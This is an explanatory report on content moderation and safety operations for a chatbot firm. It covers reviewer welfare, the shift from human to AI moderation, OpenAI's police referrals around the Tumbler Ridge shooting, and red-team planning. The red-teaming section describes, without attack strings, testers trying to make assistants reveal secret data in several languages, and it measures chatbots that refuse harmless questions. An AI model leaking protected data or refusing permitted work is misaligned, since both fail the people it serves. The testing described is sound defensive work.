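The case also shows why raters need a rule about which outputs not to score for quality. If they favour the more convincing edit of a photograph that the system should have refused to edit, and the company trains on their choices, the model gets better at breaking the policy.

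### Reducing harm to reviewers

Moderators see terrible things. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), the former TikTok moderator Lynda Ouazar lists pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. Former moderators have sued Facebook over post-traumatic stress disorder. An image generator's output is closer to TikTok's, but a text assistant will produce less graphic material than a video platform. Many harmful exchanges in the running example would be scam emails, which would not upset moderators.

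The most direct way to protect reviewers is to show them less graphic content. Meta (2026) gives repetitive review of such content as an example of work better suited to AI. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, also welcome the reduced exposure for reviewers (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

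However, more automation can make the job worse for the reviewers who remain. In the example, a reviewer reads 120 exchanges per shift. About 29 of them are harmful with the original queue, compared with about 90 after the second filter has cleared most of the false alarms. The total number of harmful exchanges that people read falls only from 950 a day to about 900, but ten people now read them instead of 33. To reduce the total, the software has to settle the clearest violations, which often include the most graphic ones, without human review.

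The firm can limit reviewers' remaining exposure by showing images small, blurred or in greyscale until the reviewer asks for more, and by keeping the sound off. It can use digital fingerprints so that nobody has to judge the same abusive picture twice. It can also mix the worst categories with ordinary ones and cap the hours anyone spends on them. These measures are cheap, but the firm should test them, since blurring slows the work and protects no one if reviewers always have to unblur the image.

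Counselling helps only if workers can get it during paid hours and do not fear that using it will count against them. Contractors are often worst off. Only 23% of workers in the Communications Workers of America survey had health insurance through their employer. Time targets also matter, because someone who must decide 20 cases an hour cannot take a ten-minute break after a distressing one. The firm could leave such breaks out of its productivity figures.

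### Training and checking reviewers

A new reviewer should start on old cases with known answers, then decide real cases that a colleague checks, and work alone only after reaching an agreed level of accuracy. Reviewers need a shorter version of this training whenever the policy changes, because some may otherwise keep applying the old rule.

Auditors then measure quality through double review, in which a second person judges a case without seeing the first verdict. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which the two reviewers agree, but it can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If each reviewer calls 1% of exchanges harmful at random, they will still agree about 98% of the time.

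A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for the two random reviewers and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two people review the same flagged exchanges, each calls 24% of them harmful, and they agree on 90%. They would agree by chance on 0.24² + 0.76², or about 64%. Kappa is therefore 0.73, which is respectable, though the reviewers still disagree on 10% of cases.

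Low agreement in one category usually means the rule is unclear, and the policy writer should rewrite it before anyone retrains the reviewers. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, because they can learn the same mistake, so auditors also slip cases that specialists have already decided into the review queue.

Firms should be careful about using audits to rank individuals. If auditors check 5% of decisions, they check about 100 per reviewer each month. A reviewer with five errors in those 100 could plausibly have a true error rate from 2% to 11%. Monthly rankings would mostly reflect luck, and would produce the kind of competition that TikTok's moderators complained about.

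Speed targets carry a similar risk. Cutting a review from three minutes to two saves about 33 cents in wages. That saving disappears if the error rate rises by about seven percentage points when a wrong decision costs the firm $5, or by a third of a point when it costs $100.

For decisions that are hard to undo, such as closing a paying customer's account, the firm can require two reviewers to agree. This doubles the work, so it would be wasteful for the whole queue. If each reviewer would wrongly close 5% of innocent accounts and their errors were independent, the pair would wrongly close only 0.25%. In practice their errors overlap, so the improvement is smaller.

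### Appeals

A user who loses an account should be able to appeal to a reviewer who did not make the original decision. This reviewer also needs to see information the first reviewer lacked, such as the user's explanation or evidence that somebody hijacked the account.

The share of appeals that succeed does not measure how often reviewers are wrong. Suppose reviewers act against users in 900 cases a day, 60 users appeal and 20 win. A third of the appeals succeed, but the known mistakes are 20 of the 900 decisions, or about 2%. That figure is a minimum because some wrongly treated users never appeal. It also leaves out harmful exchanges that reviewers let through, since nobody appeals against those. Appeals are still valuable because each successful one identifies a mistake, and several of the same kind point to a bad rule or a faulty filter.

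Appeals fail first when a company cuts staff too far. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the digital rights group APC, lists slow or inadequate responses to appeals among the long-standing failures of social media companies, especially in markets that matter less to them commercially. Dismissing the three people who handle appeals in the running example would save little, and it would remove users' main way to correct mistakes by reviewers and the software.

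### Replacing reviewers with AI

Meta and TikTok are now replacing many of their reviewers. Meta announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years and use AI wherever AI consistently outperformed existing methods. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, says Meta plans to raise that share to over 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times expects this to save billions of dollars annually. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality.

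Meta cites a series of tests in which the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations. But in November, Harrison Dupré reports, employees told the Guardian that the change had been a "mess". They said the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they should leave alone, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

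Both accounts could be true. Suppose reviewers made 100 mistakes, five of them in smaller languages. If AI doubles those five to ten but cuts the rest from 95 to 77, the total falls by 13%, to 87. Staff who work on the smaller languages would see the service get much worse even though it made fewer mistakes overall. The number of decisions matters too. If the error rate per decision falls by 13% but the system makes 20% more decisions, the total number of mistakes rises by about 4%.

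The 10% figure also implies that Meta's reviewers missed at least 9% of the violations in the tests, because a team that finds more than 91% leaves too few for anyone to find 10% more. It would therefore be unfair to compare AI with perfect human judgement.

The gains were much larger in one category. Meta reported in March that AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The 13% average therefore probably combines large improvements with small ones, and perhaps some losses. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing results for each language and type of content. Aswad and colleagues have asked it to share its test results, particularly on how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones.

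TikTok's main figure is less informative. Elton reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. That percentage covers only removed videos, so it does not measure how many harmful videos stayed up or how many of the removed ones were harmless. Even 3% of 188 million is 5.6 million videos in three months, or about 62,000 a day.

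Job cuts are also weak evidence that AI can do the work. TikTok cut trust and safety staff again in July, but it did not attribute the cuts to AI and said it was moving staff into central hubs (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes hundreds of job losses in Ireland and Spain as the companies turned to AI and also moved some of the work elsewhere. Companies can also misjudge what AI will do. Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). That plan covered the whole company, not moderators in particular.

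Some job cuts may also go too far among the staff who check automated moderation. TikTok made 11 content quality analysts redundant in December 2025, all of them union members, according to Workplace Journal's *TikTok hit with second lawsuit over union member redundancies* (2026). Four former workers, including Ouazar, are suing the company, alleging that it chose them because of their union activities. Whatever the tribunal decides, automation increases the need for auditors, because one faulty update can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before a user complains.

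### What a chatbot firm can learn from this

Automating 90% of reviews removes less than 90% of the work. If AI settled 90% of the 3,947 cases in the example and the remaining 395 took ten minutes each, the firm would still need 20 reviewers, about a third of the original 58. Meta intends to keep people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

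Meta's models also learn from past decisions by human reviewers, so they can repeat the reviewers' mistakes. A chatbot firm that trains an AI reviewer the same way needs a steady supply of new human decisions, especially after it changes its policy. This is another reason to keep a small team of good reviewers after the large team has gone.

Some of Meta's successes will not transfer to chatbots. Its systems can detect a hijacked account by a login from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile. They can also check whether users report fewer fake celebrity accounts. A chatbot has no public profiles, and its conversations have no audience to report a mistake or complain about a missing post, so an AI reviewer's errors could go unnoticed for longer than on Facebook.

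The firm can, however, tolerate more automated mistakes on individual replies than Meta can on posts, because a user loses little when one answer is wrongly blocked, while a removed post may be somebody's advertisement or political speech. It makes sense to automate decisions about single replies first and decisions about accounts last.

Before doing so, the firm can have an AI reviewer judge the same cases as its staff for a while, without acting on the AI's decisions, and send the disagreements to specialists. If the staff are wrong in 5% of cases and the AI makes 13% fewer errors, so that it is wrong in 4.35%, the firm would need about 16,500 cases to detect the difference reliably. The main queue supplies that many in just over four days, but a language with 1% of the queue would take about 14 months. For small languages, the firm will have to decide with much less evidence or keep its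 human reviewers.

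## Reporting threats and child sexual abuse material to the authorities

Blocking the reply or closing the account may not be enough for a few flagged exchanges, and the company has to decide whether to tell the authorities. An unnecessary report can send police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel, while failing to report a real threat can lead to deaths. In the United States, a company that finds child sexual abuse material must report it. Companies have so far mostly set their own rules for reporting threats of violence.

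### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process for ChatGPT. Automated systems first scan conversations and user behaviour, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and digital fingerprints of known files. A trained reviewer then examines whatever they flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation of the rules or ask for a more detailed review.

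If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates it further and rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Banning a user is a separate decision from reporting them, and the threshold is lower. OpenAI aims to ban people as soon as it finds a serious enough violation. It also closes their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones, though they can appeal. Most bans for violence do not lead to a report to the authorities.

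OpenAI has recently added steps between doing nothing and calling the police. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause the account if this happened several times. In December, it also announced warnings inside the chat.

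### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, injured around two dozen other people and killed herself, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

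OpenAI had banned her eight months earlier, after she described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025 and its automated systems flagged her account. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that about a dozen employees discussed the case. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The company did not do so because it judged that her messages did not meet its standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

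After OpenAI banned her first account, she opened a second. The company's system for detecting banned users who return missed it, and OpenAI found the account only after her name became public. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged this in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting.

The letter also said that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, the means and the time. The risk still has to be imminent and credible, but investigators can now infer this from less information. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

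O'Leary dates the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the shooting. If OpenAI had reviewed its recent bans when it relaxed the criteria, it might have referred this account in time. A firm that changes its threshold should review its earlier bans, at least for violent cases from the past year, which should be few enough for specialists to reread.

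Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A referral might have made no difference, since the attack happened despite what the police already knew, but only the police could have connected her ChatGPT messages with the guns.

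OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). Those refusals may well have kept dangerous details from her, but so many for one person are also a strong warning sign, and they are easy to count. A firm that logs refusals by user can refer anyone with an unusually high number to a reviewer, even if no single message would have triggered a filter.

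### Who made the decision

Victims and their families are suing OpenAI, partly because it did not warn the police. Their lawyers claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Thirty complaints filed in September also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, one complaint alleges that the company rejected two recommendations to refer the account.

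OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR that Lehane had no part in the original decision, that the investigators report to Kwon, not Lehane, and that public relations played no role. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

In a statement to NPR, Kwon did not deny the Wall Street Journal's report that some employees wanted to make a referral. The two sides mainly disagree about who turned them down and why. A judge has ordered the release of the ChatGPT records with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The records should show how alarming the messages were, but not what happened inside the company.

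### What the number of referrals shows

OpenAI reported users to law enforcement more than 200 times between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new criteria increased referrals, or by how much.

Even a large increase in referrals would not show that OpenAI's judgement has improved, because referrals can also rise when a service gains users or improves its detection. The 200 referrals could include 100 people who were about to hurt someone, or only two. As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they concerned, or how many users and conversations they came from.

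OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots and links to two news reports as support. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was arrested around 20 June. The referral therefore came before the third quarter began and is not one of the 200.

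A case in Florida had a clearer outcome. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in a car park and said he had bought guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The referral may have saved the woman's life. But he had given a target, a method and a date, so the case would probably have met the old standard too and is weak evidence about the new one.

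To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know what happened after the borderline referrals, and how many of the people OpenAI reviewed but did not refer later hurt someone. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing either piece of information.

### Should the threshold be lower?

The best argument for a lower reporting threshold is that a needless police visit, though frightening, is usually much less bad than a shooting. The company also sees only the conversation, while the police may know about any guns the user has. Some people would take the decision away from companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the shooting shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

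Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against lowering the standard for reporting users to the police. Geist argues that a duty to report more would push companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same logic would apply to emails, text messages and stored documents. With a low standard, harmless users could face police investigations "or worse". Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make each year, and would have the government set uniform rules if those standards proved too strict. OpenAI says it also considers the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes users and their families.

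People tell chatbots about violent and suicidal thoughts partly because they believe nobody else will find out. If they expect a police visit, some will stop, and the chatbot can no longer steer them towards help. This drawback of reporting is harder to measure than the others.

A simple rule shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the probability that a user will attack someone, s the chance that a referral would prevent it, M the cost of an attack and B the cost of reporting a harmless person. A referral is worthwhile when

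p × s × M > (1 − p) × B

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral and the police could prevent one in ten attacks, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking. If an attack is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a strict standard leads to 200 referrals, including 20 future attackers, and a loose one leads to 5,000, including 30. The loose standard adds 4,800 referrals to reach ten more attackers, so each extra person referred has about a 0.2% chance of attacking. That is too low to justify a referral under the first assumption but high enough under the second, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the threshold. The rule also leaves out users who stop seeking help and police forces that could not properly follow up 5,000 reports.

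OpenAI seems right to have stopped expecting users to spell out the whole plan, since its old standard missed a case that several of its own staff found alarming. Going much further is harder to defend without data on what happens after referrals. Geist's demand for published standards and counts is compatible with either choice, whether or not OpenAI goes further, and meeting it would provide some of that data.

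A lower threshold for sending a case to a specialist is much easier to defend, because a mistake there wastes only staff time. But the company then needs enough staff to review the cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing ChatGPT messages it has to read.

### Child sexual abuse material

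US law gives companies far less discretion over reporting child sexual abuse material than over reporting threats. An online service that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports on to the police. The law does not require the service to search for such material.

OpenAI now files far more reports than it used to. The figures below come from OpenAI's letter to a US senator, its report for early 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page.

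| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

OpenAI's latest figure comes to about 700 reports a day, compared with about two police referrals a day for violence. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which OpenAI made only about 1%.

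As ROOST notes, such figures measure how much companies detect and report, not how much abuse there is. They also don't count offenders or children, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases. A small group of companies files most of the reports, while thousands of registered services report too little or nothing, and those that report nothing may not be looking for abuse material.

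OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company detects and reports child sexual abuse material. OpenAI checks uploads with fingerprint matching and a classifier made by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. Human experts review conversations when a classifier flags possible abuse. The child safety team reports both uploads and requests for such material, and bans the accounts. If there is evidence that a child is still being abused, staff investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling.

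If each of the 700 daily reports took ten minutes, the work would occupy about 35 employees, calculated in the same way as for ordinary review. The time matters because poor reports create work for investigators. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that a person review each case before the company reports it. The report should identify the account, include the files, prompts, times and likely location, and state whether the material appears to be AI-generated. It should also clearly mark any sign of imminent harm.

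The same document advises companies to group reports by user or incident instead of filing one for each file. OpenAI seems to have done little of this in early 2026. By its own figures, it reported almost exactly one piece of content per report, compared with more than three in 2024. The average could mislead, since some reports may contain no files and others many.

### What a deploying firm should settle in advance

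The firm in the running example will rarely face these decisions. Its specialists see 79 cases a day in the staffing plan above. If, for illustration, one in 500 of those required a decision about whether to file a police report, the specialists would face about one such decision a week. At a similar rate, they will get little practice, so they need written rules and an occasional rehearsal.

The table is a suggested starting point. The firm's lawyers should check it against the law in every country the firm serves, because reporting duties and limits on sharing personal data differ.

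| Situation | Who decides | How fast | When to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against an identifiable person or place, with signs of a plan | On-call specialist | Within an hour, to the local police | The threat is credible, even if some details are missing |
| Repeated violent talk without a clear target | Two specialists, with an outside expert if they are unsure | Within a day | The pattern suggests real intent |
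| Apparent child sexual abuse material | Trained reviewer | The same day, or at once if a child is in danger | Always, once the reviewer has confirmed that it appears to be such material |

For the second row, the firm has to decide what happens when the specialists disagree. Closing an account can reasonably require two people to agree, but for a threat to life it may be better to let either one make the report. If each specialist would miss 30% of real threats and their errors were independent, together they would miss only 9%. But they would also make more false reports. If each would wrongly report 10% of harmless users, together they would report 19%.

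A senior manager may still need the power to stop a report, but should have to give written reasons. Nobody responsible for publicity or sales should have that power. If OpenAI had kept and published a record of such reasons for June 2025, there would be much less to argue about now.

The firm should normally make the report itself, because it may know the user's name and address while the provider sees only a scrambled identifier. The firm needs an account with NCMEC and a list of police contacts before the first case arrives. OpenAI agreed to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police only after the shooting.

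A report to the authorities should include the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. In the Brazilian case, the defence lawyer complains that investigators received only the man's side of the conversation. The police may also ask follow-up questions, or contact the firm before it has reported anything, so someone there should know how to check and answer a request. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests.

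One named person should then inform the provider and pass on the user's identifier, so that the provider can look for the same behaviour elsewhere. The same person should receive warnings from the provider. OpenAI notifies developers when it sees their users trying to create or upload child abuse material and gives them a chance to ban the user. If a developer fails to deal with a persistent pattern, OpenAI bans the developer. The firm should not assume that such a warning means OpenAI has already reported the user to NCMEC with everything investigators need. If each company leaves the report to the other, nobody will look for the child, which is worse than investigators losing some time to a duplicate report.

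## Planning and staffing a red-team exercise

Filters, reviewers and police reports deal with failures once a real user is involved. Red-teaming may let the firm find some of the same failures before release, when nobody has been hurt.

In a typical exercise, the firm first defines the system and the harms that matter, then decides how much access the testers will have and recruits them. The testers probe the product, record what happens and rank their findings. Developers then fix the faults, the testers try again, and somebody decides whether the product is ready.

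### Microsoft's 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of machine learning. By October 2024, the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. The products included bare models that customers reach through the cloud and "systems", such as assistants and plug-ins with a model inside.

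The team describes each failure by five elements: the system, the actor (the person the testers imitate), the actor's steps, the weakness that makes the failure possible, and its impact. In one operation, the system was an image generator and the actor was an ordinary user. The testers wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying anyone's gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand. The weakness was bias in the model, and the impact was content that could reinforce stereotypes.

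Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from these operations, which amount to the following advice:

1. Start from what the system can do and where people will use it.
2. Try simple attacks first, because real attackers do.
3. Do not treat a benchmark as a substitute for red-teaming.
4. Use automation to cover more ground.
5. Leave the difficult judgements to people.
6. Expect harmful content to be widespread and hard to measure.
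7. Look for old security flaws as well as new ones, since language models make the old ones worse.
8. Never regard the work as finished.

The first lesson is to start with the possible harm and work backwards to the ways it could happen. This probably saves the most money because it rules out many tests. For example, a small model that can give little information about weapons may not need to be tested on them.

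Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 red-team operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. If 100 operations cover about 125 products, as the earlier ratio suggests, the red team tests only about one product for every 20 products and features reviewed. For the reviews, employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then selects the requirements the product must meet. A smaller firm can similarly reserve full exercises for new products and risky features and run a short retest for everything else.

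### What the provider's tests leave out

A firm has reason to test its product even if the provider has already tested the underlying model, because the product adds the firm's own instructions, documents, filters and connections to other software. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that two applications built on the same model may be vulnerable to very different attacks. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that application developers may trust the underlying model to be safe enough.

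In one operation, Microsoft's red team found an outdated component in a video-processing application that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Testing the model alone would not have revealed it. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

A pilot in Singapore shows how much the relevant risks depend on the product. The AI Verify Foundation, a government-owned non-profit, matched 17 firms that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testers (*Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). Testers checked 15 of the 17 applications for inaccurate or incomplete answers and nine for unsafe content. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. A company with public-sector clients in Malaysia was worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. A model provider would find it hard to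 decide what counts as a pass for either concern.

Whatever the provider has tested, the deploying firm still has to test:

- its own instructions to the model, and any documents or customer records the model can read
- its filters, including what happens when one of them fails
- every action the assistant can take, such as sending a message or issuing a refund
- the subjects and languages that its own users bring
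- harmless requests that the product ought to answer

The provider's results are still useful for deciding what to focus on. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's digital regulator, treats them as one factor in estimating how likely a risk is. Good results on weapons, for instance, could justify spending less time on that topic and more on the refund system.

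### Setting the scope, the pass mark and the access

The firm already has a list of harms from its filter policy, but it can't test all of them equally. IMDA describes two ways to narrow the list. The firm can rate each risk in a comprehensive catalogue, or it can start with what matters most to the firm and the people its product affects. The second is often faster, but the firm may later find it harder to explain why it left a risk out. A firm with a medical product probably needs to use the first.

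The firm should also set its pass marks before testing begins. IMDA says there is no universal standard, because a diagnostic tool has to be more accurate than a general enquiry bot. The firm in the running example might decide not to launch if testers can reproduce any reply that encourages self-harm, or if the assistant refuses more than 2% of harmless test questions. If it chooses these limits after seeing the results, pressure to meet the launch date will make almost any result look acceptable.

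Testers can have the same access as an ordinary user, or also see the system prompt, the filters' decisions and the documents the model retrieved. User access is more realistic, but it may not reveal which part of the product failed. In the Singapore pilot, testers who could not see the intermediate steps had trouble finding the cause of a fault. A sensible compromise is to start testers with user access, then give them a separate copy of the product with full logs and invented customer data.

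A red team and its host need to agree on rules before testing starts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red-teaming with the older practice of testing computer networks, finds that AI red teams often have no explicit way of holding each other and their hosts accountable. The testers in the example could agree to stay within set limits and report anything severe the same day. In return, the firm would name a contact and answer every finding in writing. The firm also needs the provider's permission so that the tests do not get its account suspended.

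### Who should be on the team

A *security tester* examines the whole product for weaknesses, including the ordinary software around the model. The tester needs to know how attackers combine small faults, but may know little about medicine or insurance.

A *domain specialist* judges whether an answer is dangerous. Microsoft's team found that language models could reliably identify hate speech or explicit sexual content in other models' replies but were less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, so it brought in experts for those. A doctor who spends two days on the exercise may therefore be more useful than a security tester who spends another week.

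A native speaker tests each important language, because they know what its speakers would find offensive. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

In a larger exercise in Singapore in January 2026, over 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make simulated assistants reveal secret data, in both English and a language of their own country. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), three of the four kinds of attack succeeded more often in the regional languages than in English. The success rate rose from 22% to 53% for one kind, but by only one percentage point for another. The fourth kind worked better in English. The assistants ran on two fairly small open-weight models, so the rates may not apply to a leading commercial model, but the differences are large enough that a firm should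 not rely on English tests alone.

A *tool engineer* sets up the test copy, keeps the records and automates the repetitive work. Microsoft added automated support to its fully manual testing because it had too many products for people to test by hand. The *product owner* explains what the product is for, arranges access and makes sure developers have time to fix what the testers find.

In a small firm, one person may fill two of these roles. IMDA also recommends including the product's intended users, who may notice harms that experts miss. For a companion app, someone on the team should be able to judge how a lonely or distressed person would take a reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this kind of judgement the clearest reason to use human testers.

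Testers may see as much disturbing material as moderators do, and their job is to try to make the model produce more of it. Microsoft's team lets testers step away when they need to and offers mental health support. A firm that hires testers for only two weeks should give them the same protection.

### Recording and ranking what the testers find

A useful record of a failure lets someone who was not there reproduce it. Microsoft's scheme of system, actor, steps, weakness and impact is a good start. The tester should add the full conversation, the date, the versions of the model and instructions, and which filters were on. Even then the failure may not recur, because the same prompt can produce different answers. In the Singapore exercise, identical prompts sometimes revealed the secret and sometimes did not.

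Testers should repeat a serious finding many times before ranking it, to estimate how often it occurs. Suppose ten people a day deliberately try to trigger one fault, and half of them succeed. That fault causes five harmful replies a day. A second fault appears only once in every 50 replies to an ordinary question, but users ask that question 2,000 times a day, so it causes 40. If the replies are equally harmful, developers should fix the second fault first, although the first would make a more impressive demonstration. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the same content is probably worse when it reaches someone who was not trying to get it.

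IMDA advises keeping the scoring as simple as possible, because people struggle to apply complicated scales consistently. For a single reply, it is often enough to mark it as harmful or not harmful. The firm can then rate the fault separately by how badly it could hurt someone, how often it is likely to occur, and whether a person would catch it before it did damage.

### Fixing, retesting and deciding on release

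Developers may be able to fix a fault by changing the instructions, adding a filter or removing a feature. The testers then repeat the original attempt and try variations on it, because a fix that blocks only the exact wording in the test report is of little use. They also check that the product still answers harmless questions.

Microsoft used several such rounds to make its Phi-3 models safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, and do not expect the process to make any system unbreakable. The firm should also keep a permanent test for each fault it fixes. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes RAMPART, a tool the company has released that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests.

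At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks, product teams develop the fixes, and a central process checks before release that the fixes address the risks. This division of work protects the red team from pressure to call its own repairs successful, but it works only if the people running the final check can stop a launch.

In the running example, the power to delay the launch should belong to someone outside the product team whose bonus does not depend on the launch date, such as the head of risk. The product owner could appeal to the chief executive, who would have to give written reasons for overruling the delay. The firm could also launch in a limited form, by releasing the assistant to a small group, leaving out one language or turning off refunds. If the second fault above is still present, a two-week delay would prevent about 560 harmful replies. That is a good reason to wait if the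 replies give dangerous medical advice, but a poor one if they are mildly rude.

### Employees, contractors or a specialist firm

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that many of the tests in the Singapore pilot took the deploying firm and the tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, while a few took hundreds of hours. Fifty to 100 hours is about 6 to 13 eight-hour person-days. Prices are harder to find, and the pilot did not produce a price list, so the rates in this table are assumptions.

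| Who tests | Assumed cost per day | Independence | Knowledge of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | $800 | Low, since they share the developers' assumptions and launch date | High |
| Individual contractors | $1,000 | Moderate, if they do not report to the product team | Low for the first few days |
| Specialist firm | $2,000 | Higher, though it may want repeat business | Low at first, but it has seen other products fail |

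At these rates, an employee who works 220 days a year costs $176,000. The same money would buy 176 days from a contractor or 88 from a specialist firm, so hiring a full-time tester makes sense only if a company has enough testing or other useful security work to fill the year.

Kennedy and colleagues summarise the usual criticisms of internal teams: they know too much about the product to test it blind, they prefer the developers' categories of harm to those of users, and they are not diverse enough. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that no single internal team has all the necessary expertise, languages and regional knowledge. The company worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red-teaming over the past year, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological weapons. In July 2026 it also launched an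 alliance of outside testers and researchers.

The alliance also gives money to universities, but these gifts don't show what a test costs. NYU (2026) announced that its Alignment Research Group had received an unrestricted $25,000 for its own research.

A specialist firm usually brings its own software, as ten of the testers in the Singapore pilot did. They had difficulty installing it on clients' networks in the time available, so a buyer should arrange installation before the paid days begin. Some were also reluctant to say much publicly about their methods. The contract should entitle the buyer to the full test conversations, since developers can't fix problems from a score alone. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* describes a planned scheme to recognise competent testers, which may soon make it easier for buyers to compare them.

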